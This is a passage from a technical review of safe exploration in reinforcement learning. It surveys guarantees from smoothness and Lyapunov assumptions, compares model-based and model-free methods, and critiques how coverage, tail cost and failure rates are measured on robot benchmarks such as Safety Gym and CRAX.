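- A simulator or a set of recorded data provides an approximate model, which is useful for safety if the designer can also limit its error.
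- A supplied safe set, or a control barrier function, tells the robot directly where it may go.

A robot can operate with only a safe starting policy, but it also needs an assumption such as smoothness to judge actions outside that policy. Smoothness can't replace the starting policy, because the robot still needs a safe place to begin. Yang and colleagues, in their work on the equilibrium between feasible zone and uncertain model, assume an initial safe region and prove that expanding it requires some form of continuity. Once the agent has found the largest region that its current model certifies, it can expand that region only if data from inside it improve the model outside it.

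*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts without a model of the machine. It assumes smooth dynamics, one control known to be safe and one known to bring the machine to where it can be reset. It also requires upper limits on how irregularly the safety and reset probabilities can vary with the control.

Data collected safely can disprove a smoothness assumption but cannot confirm it. If a designer assumes that the safety margin changes by at most 1 per metre, two measurements can show a steeper change. But even a million measurements that fit the assumption cannot rule out a sudden drop just beyond the region the robot has visited. All the guarantees below therefore depend on assumptions that the robot cannot fully check while staying safe.

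### How a safety margin certifies new states

Let m(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the hazard, that is zero or more wherever state s is safe. It is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|m(s) − m(s′)| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

for every pair of states. One measurement then gives a lower limit for all the states around it:

m(s′) ≥ m(s) − L · ‖s − s′‖

If the robot measures a margin of 0.3 and L is 1, every state within 0.3 is safe. A state 0.2 away has a margin of at least 0.1, so the robot can go there and measure again. If it has moved parallel to the hazard, the margin may still be 0.3, and the certified region now reaches 0.5 from the first position. If it has moved straight towards the hazard, the new margin is 0.1, which certifies only the next 0.1, up to the edge of the hazard.

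Measurement errors and a cautious choice of L both shrink these steps. With L set to 1, a reading of 0.3 that may be wrong by 0.05 certifies states only up to 0.25 away. If the designer sets L to 3 when the true value is 1, an exact reading of 0.3 certifies states only up to 0.1 away. Setting L too low is dangerous because the formula can then certify unsafe states. If the designer sets L to 1 when the true value is 2, the formula certifies a state 0.2 away even though its margin could be −0.1.

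The robot also needs a signal that changes gradually. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the hazard's edge has no Lipschitz constant, because it changes by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to the dynamics. For each state and action, their program keeps a set of possible next states. It finds the largest region that the agent can stay inside whichever of those next states occurs, and the agent then tries every action allowed there. The program uses the results to rule out next states elsewhere that would break the Lipschitz condition. It repeats these steps until neither the region nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration.

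The method was tested on a simulated mass on a track, with positions, speeds and pushes restricted to whole numbers. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the largest possible safe region found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The sudden drop at 2.00 probably comes from the whole-number grid. A measurement one unit away can rule out a next state two units from the measured result if the constant is 1.90, but not if it is 2.00. Initial knowledge mattered just as much. The agent found the whole region when it knew the exact dynamics within two units of rest, but only 0.44% of it when it knew them within one unit.

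Yang and colleagues advise designers who do not know the constant to start with a high value and lower it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But if the robot is still stuck, the designer has no safe way to tell whether lowering the constant further would take it below the true value.

### Why the agent must be able to return

A moving robot can be in a safe position but unable to stop in time. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore allow an exploratory action only if the current policy can bring the robot back. They use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If the policy lowers v at every step from any state where v is at most c, the robot never leaves that region and eventually reaches the target, as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

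To check an untried action, their program predicts the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error. The action is acceptable if v at the next state is at most c even in the worst case within that margin. If v at the next state changes smoothly with the state and action, this result can extend to similar state-action pairs. Suppose c is 1, the worst-case v for one pair is 0.7, and v at the next state changes by at most 2 per unit of change in state or action. Every pair within 0.15 of that one is then acceptable, because v can rise by at most 0.3.

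Planning methods can require every plan to end with the robot back in a set of states known to be safe, as in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019). If the program later fails to find a new plan, the robot can finish the old one.

Returning also lets the agent repeat an experiment. Brogat-Motte and colleagues need several runs from the same starting conditions to measure how much chance affects the outcome. Their method therefore estimates the probability that a run will end where a reset is possible, and uses only controls for which this probability and the probability of staying safe are both high enough. A drone can usually fly back to its starting point, but operators can often reset a chemical reactor only before irreversible reactions begin. The method limits risk at each moment separately,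 so small risks can still add up over a run.

Some safe regions stay unexplored because no chain of certified states leads to them. If a hazard cuts the floor in two, the robot's certified region stops at the near edge of the hazard, even if the far side is safe. Yang and colleagues note that someone would have to restart exploration there.

The same can happen with policies. Suppose a car drives at a fixed speed down a narrow road and can pass an obstacle on either side. If the known safe policy passes on the left, gradually changing it to pass on the right will at some point make the car hit the obstacle. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

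### Guarantees for agents that learn a model

The strongest guarantees for safe exploration mostly come from methods in which the agent learns a model of the dynamics. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the newer methods in January, and Vignola and colleagues published another in May. The table compares these two with three others. Every method also needs a limit on how irregular the dynamics can be.

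| Work | What the designer must supply | What the guarantee covers during learning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | An approximate model, a Lyapunov function and a policy that is safe in a small region | The machine never leaves the region from which it can return | At least 1 − δ |
| As and colleagues | At least one policy that meets the cost budget | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode | At least 1 − δ |
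| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that meets the budget under every plausible model | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode | At least 1 − δ |
| Vignola and colleagues | A policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every plausible model | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode | At least 1 − 2δ |
| Yang and colleagues | A set of possible next states for every action, and a first safe region | The agent never enters an unsafe state | Certain, if the assumptions hold |

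The method of As and colleagues certifies whole policies much as the margin certifies states. Suppose the budget is 25 and a known safe policy costs at most 18 under every plausible model. The agent can then add to its safe set any policy whose cost differs from the first one's by at most 7. It first uses only safe policies to explore where its model is most uncertain, and then starts to maximise the task reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never expand the safe set far enough to include the best policy.

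The agent is also guaranteed to find, after enough episodes, a nearly optimal policy among those it could certify. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

Wendl and colleagues use their cautious policy as a backup. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 12, an action with an estimated future cost of 9 is acceptable, but one with an estimate of 14 is not. Recovery RL has a similar switch but has to learn its recovery policy, which was its weak point.

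The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the backup would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would have collected, so it learns to avoid triggering the backup whenever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. Apart from a factor for the complexity of the dynamics, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average shortfall.

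Vignola and colleagues' guarantee requires at least one of their sampled models to be close to the real machine. For this to happen with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples M must be at least

ln δ / ln( 1 − e^(−pK) )

where p is the number of state dimensions, and K grows with the complexity of the dynamics and the accuracy required. If K is 1 and δ is 0.05, 21 samples are enough in two dimensions, but 45 dimensions require about 10²⁰. The researchers describe the bound as conservative and used 30 samples in their tests with Gaussian processes.

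They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint that each policy must visit states where the model's total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the constraint changes nothing. Exploration ends once no safe policy can satisfy the constraint.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that would fall if it leaned too far. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the region from which the pendulum could recover was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the practical version used a fixed margin of two standard deviations, which gives high confidence for each state but not for all states at once. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on resetting the machine by hand at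 every step. It also checks safety on a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The agent developed by As and colleagues incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration on either a pendulum or a cart with a pole. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur safety costs, so the caution mattered. After exploration, the cautious agent earned somewhat less reward than that version.

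For tasks with camera images, neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which it did not have to be safe. The agent then still broke the safety constraint, but far less than the other methods did. The warm-up supplied the prior knowledge that the theory requires, so these results do not show that an agent can learn safely from the first step.

Wendl and colleagues started from policies trained on inaccurate simulators. In five simulated tasks, their agent stayed within its budget throughout learning and did at least as well as the other methods that stayed within theirs. They then trained a remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the car earned about twice the reward of its starting policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

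Vignola and colleagues also used a race car. Each observation contained 45 numbers, and the prior knowledge consisted of recorded drives. Over three runs, their method improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost budget, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch a tyre and still meet the budget.

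In simulated tests, two methods of sampling models produced no violations on the pendulum or the cart. A third method exceeded the cart's budget of 1.5 by at most 0.025, averaged over five runs.

These results on real machines are encouraging, but the experiments on both cars used ensembles of neural networks, which the proofs for Gaussian processes do not cover. Both methods also need someone to reset the machine between episodes, and they limit the expected cost rather than the cost at each step.

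Yang and colleagues' guarantee is the strictest, and they report no violations in three simulated tasks. On a pendulum, exploration stopped after 14 rounds, before the region reached its largest possible size. Their program's running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so it suits only small problems.

### What a model-free learner can be promised

A model-free agent can have a strong safety guarantee if its policy has only a few adjustable parameters. Safe Bayesian optimisation treats the cost as a smooth function of those parameters and certifies new values with the same kind of margin. Suppose a controller with a gain of 1 has a cost of 19, the budget is 25, and the cost changes by at most 20 per unit of gain. Any gain between 0.7 and 1.3 is safe to try. Such methods have worked well on real systems but are hard to scale beyond a few parameters, according to As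 and colleagues. A neural network has thousands.

For neural networks, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit how much one update can raise the cost. The agent collects data with its current policy. The program then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that meets two conditions: its estimated cost is within the budget d, and its action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The new policy's expected discounted cost is then at most

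d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that one step of the new policy can change the expected future cost, on average, from any state.

Like the limit for MICE, this bound is often too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the discounted total cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs 0 or 1, that total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 with the same γ and ε would require δ to be about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning very slow. With γ = 0.9 and the original δ and ε, the allowed excess is only 1.3. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a related bound that also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1. Neither bound includes errors in estimating the costs from a limited number of episodes.

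Achiam and colleagues' bound holds even when the dynamics are not smooth, because a small change in action probabilities can change an average cost only by a limited amount. But the bound does not solve the problem of the two worlds, because an agent that presses the unknown button once in a thousand episodes has a low average cost even if the button destroys the robot.

The practical algorithm uses approximations and can exceed the cost limit. If it finds no acceptable update, it takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

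In tests on a simulated point robot, a four-legged robot with 32 state dimensions and a humanoid with 102, the method kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while a method with an ordinary multiplier often overshot or became too cautious. With a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 let the four-legged robot incur very high costs, and a weight of 5 stopped it from earning any reward. These results are much better than the bound guarantees, but they are averages over many episodes and do not show that any single episode was safe.

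Other model-free guarantees are also limited. A conservative safety critic can bound the probability of failure during training, but only if its estimates are cautious enough. Wolf and colleagues' convergence guarantee covers only the final policy.

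## How can one tell whether exploration was both wide and safe?

A claim of safe exploration needs separate measurements of coverage and safety, because an agent can stay safe by never leaving its starting corner or cover the whole floor by driving through every hazard. Both measurements are easy to get wrong.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure is the number of cells the agent has entered at least once. Binned entropy also reflects how evenly the agent divides its visits among the cells, and nearest-neighbour entropy measures evenness without using cells. The table compares these measures for four robots on the square floor after very long runs. The last column gives the value a nearest-neighbour estimate would approach with enough samples.

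| Where the robot spends its time | Cells entered | Binned entropy | Entropy without cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole floor | 100 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Evenly over a quarter of the floor | 25 | 3.22 | −1.39 |
| 90% in one cell, the rest evenly over the others | 100 | 0.78 | −3.82 |
| Equally in every cell, but only in a patch 0.01 wide at its centre | 100 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

The robot in the last row has the maximum score on both cell-based measures, although it has visited only 1% of the floor. If the two axes were the angle and speed of a joint, it would have tried only narrow bands around ten angles and ten speeds. Cells 0.01 wide would reveal the gaps, but there would be 10,000 of them, and 10,000 uniformly random visits would fill only about 63%. Cell counts are therefore comparable only between agents with the same cells and the same number of samples. Nearest-neighbour entropy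 detects the gaps without cells, but it depends on the units and does not distinguish sensor noise from real variety.

The third robot has entered every cell but hardly explores. Yang and colleagues, who developed the neighbour counts for choosing goals, saw a milder version of this in their grid worlds, where every method reached full coverage but the entropies differed substantially. But falling entropy is not always a bad sign. On a pendulum task, their agent's entropy fell during training because it had to swing through common positions repeatedly to reach rare ones.

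Entropy can also make large differences look small because it is logarithmic. On a grid of 2,500 cells, an agent that spreads its visits evenly over half the cells still has 91% of the maximum entropy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, random actions covered less than half as much as the new method, but the entropies were 0.71 for random actions and 0.89 for the new method.

Researchers should not score an agent only with the estimator that it learned to maximise. Suppose ten policies have the same true entropy, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 0.3 too high. Testing that policy on new episodes removes this error, but not a systematic one. For example, nearest-neighbour estimates are too high near walls, so an agent can raise its score by staying near them, and its score on new episodes will be too high for the same reason.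 Yang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training with neighbour counts and scoring on a grid. For their eight-dimensional task, they scored with nearest-neighbour entropy, which is closely related to the counts used in training, so that result is weaker evidence.

Success on later tasks shows whether the agent visited useful states, and measuring it doesn't require estimating entropy. But the result depends on the tasks. A robot that varied only its position during exploration will do well if every later task is to reach a position. Researchers should choose the tasks before exploration starts, include some that need unusual speeds or postures, and count exploration steps as part of training.

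Coverage also has to be compared with the maximum the safety constraint allows. A point robot that never enters its hazard can reach at most 80 of the 100 cells, so 80 is a perfect score for it. A robot that has entered 95 cells must have entered at least 15 hazardous ones.

### Measuring safety

An average cost of 25 per episode can mean a cost of 25 in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest. In the second case, a test of ten episodes would include none of the 250-cost episodes 35% of the time, and the measured average would be zero.

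*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) therefore also measures the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a form of conditional value at risk. In the example above, this is 25 for the steady robot and 250 for the other. The paper tests five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was constrained policy optimisation on one task, where the average cost was 19 but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

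Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks, but the return fell towards zero and the cost in the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. On tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within the budget and still earned high returns. Most results come from three training runs of a million steps each, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues used for their Point robots, so longer training might have reduced some of the costs.

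The worst episode is also worth reporting, but how bad it is depends on how many episodes the researchers ran. If one episode in 200 ends in disaster, a test of 100 episodes has a 39% chance of including at least one disaster, and a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance.

None of these figures shows what happened during training. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring that with the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode had a total cost of 25. They want the rate to include everything the agent did, not only separate test episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested their policies with the randomness switched off, so their figures leave out the cost of random exploration.

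Averaging cost over a long run can hide a bad start, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent's cost is 200 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 5 in each of the next 9,000. Its average cost is 24.5, just within a budget of 25. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) instead average only the excess over the budget across training, then divide by the budget. This agent would score 0.7, because it exceeded the budget by 175 in a tenth of its episodes. An agent whose cost was 24.5 in every episode would score zero.

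Tomilin and colleagues used this measure to compare four algorithms. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. The algorithm that learned fastest overall also had the largest excess on seven of the eight tasks.

Another useful figure is the share of checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) that meet the budget. Wolf and colleagues used it to compare their penalty with a multiplier. The tolerance matters because a checkpoint whose true cost equals the budget will fail about half of its tests through random variation alone.

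### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a trained policy completes 300 independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a rate just under 1% remains possible. In general, n episodes without a failure give the upper limit

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

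To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, researchers would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure. After 300 episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% if the robot never failed and about 1.6% if it failed once.

The limit applies only to a fixed policy under the test conditions, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Episodes from only a few training runs are also not independent evidence about an algorithm. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a new method for safe reinforcement learning, reports results from 500 test episodes, 100 for each of five trained policies. If 500 such episodes contained no failure, the limit on the average failure rate of those five policies would be 0.6%. But even if all five policies were safe, the chance that the next training run would produce an unsafe one could still be as high as 45%.

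Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of training runs affects uncertainty in the final score. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs helped less. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20.

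### The standard test suites

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Its three robots, Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo, have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. They have to avoid dangerous areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. By default, each unsafe step adds 1 to the agent's total cost. The suite does not set a limit on this total, and the usual limit of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments.

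Those experiments covered 18 environments with three training runs each. PPO with a multiplier removed 97% of the unconstrained agent's excess cost but kept only 24% of its return. Constrained policy optimisation kept 78% of the return but removed only 41% of the excess cost. It had kept the cost close to the limit in Achiam and colleagues' own tests, so success on a few tasks may not carry over to others.

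*Safety-Gymnasium* added a race car, another four-legged robot, speed limits for simulated walkers and a pair of robot hands. One task with the hands adds a cost of 1 for each step in which a finger joint leaves a range of ±10°. Researchers still use the suite, usually with a cost budget of 25. *SGPC* also tests budgets of 15 and 5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero and reports a probability of safety alongside the reward.

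CRAX, the suite that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, runs on graphics processors. At its peak it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, which makes many training runs practical. It has eight robots and eight tasks, including crouching under a low ceiling and walking with some feet off the ground. None of the seven safe learning algorithms tested was best on every task, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

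The budget is again 25, but it does not always mean 25 unsafe steps. In some hazards the cost grows with depth. If it rises steadily from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre, a robot halfway in incurs a cost of 0.5 per step and can stay for 50 steps before using up the budget. A budget can also be too high to test safety. On the easiest versions of two tasks, an agent that ignored the cost still stayed within the budget.

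### What the suites leave out

In these suites, an accident adds to the cost or ends the episode, and the next episode starts with an intact robot. A collision that would destroy a real robot may add 1 to the cost, the same as a moment at the edge of a hazard. The usual costs also exclude wear, so an agent can jerk its motors throughout training without increasing its cost.

Sensors in simulated benchmarks generally work as designed. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) partly fills this gap by letting researchers add disturbances to the robot's commands, measurements and physical properties. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds simulated damage to tests of robot manipulation. *Safety-Gymnasium* acknowledges that it does not cover every kind of constraint, such as those for working with people, and that its results may not carry over to real machines.

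The standard scores are return and cost, so even a perfect result does not show how widely an agent explored. Researchers have to measure coverage themselves. Because the layouts change between episodes, the same spot may be safe in one and hazardous in the next, so a map of visited positions is not enough.

### A reporting checklist

Ray and colleagues first rank every agent that satisfies the constraint above every agent that breaks it, then compare returns and cost rates. Exploration can be judged in the same order, with coverage in place of return. The table lists what a report should contain and applies that list to the race car that Wendl and colleagues trained on real hardware. Their experiment is good evidence of learning within an average budget, but it was not designed to measure coverage or rare failures.

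| What to report | The race car |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge, and any accidents it took to get it | A cautious policy from a physics-based simulator |
| What counts as unsafe, and whether the limit applies on average or at every step | The car had to avoid three tyres, with a limit on the average cost per episode |
| Coverage by at least two measures, one of them not used in training | The learning curves show reward and cost, not coverage |
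| Cost over the whole of training | The average over five runs stayed within the budget throughout |
| The worst episodes | The curves show the mean and its standard error, which do not reveal the worst episode |
| Share of checkpoints within the budget | All of them, judged by the average over the five runs |
| Number of independent runs, and the failure rate they allow | Five, so even if every run was safe, the chance of an unsafe run could be as high as 45% |
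| Resets, faults and wear | Someone had to reset the car between episodes, and its controls and position measurements had real delays |
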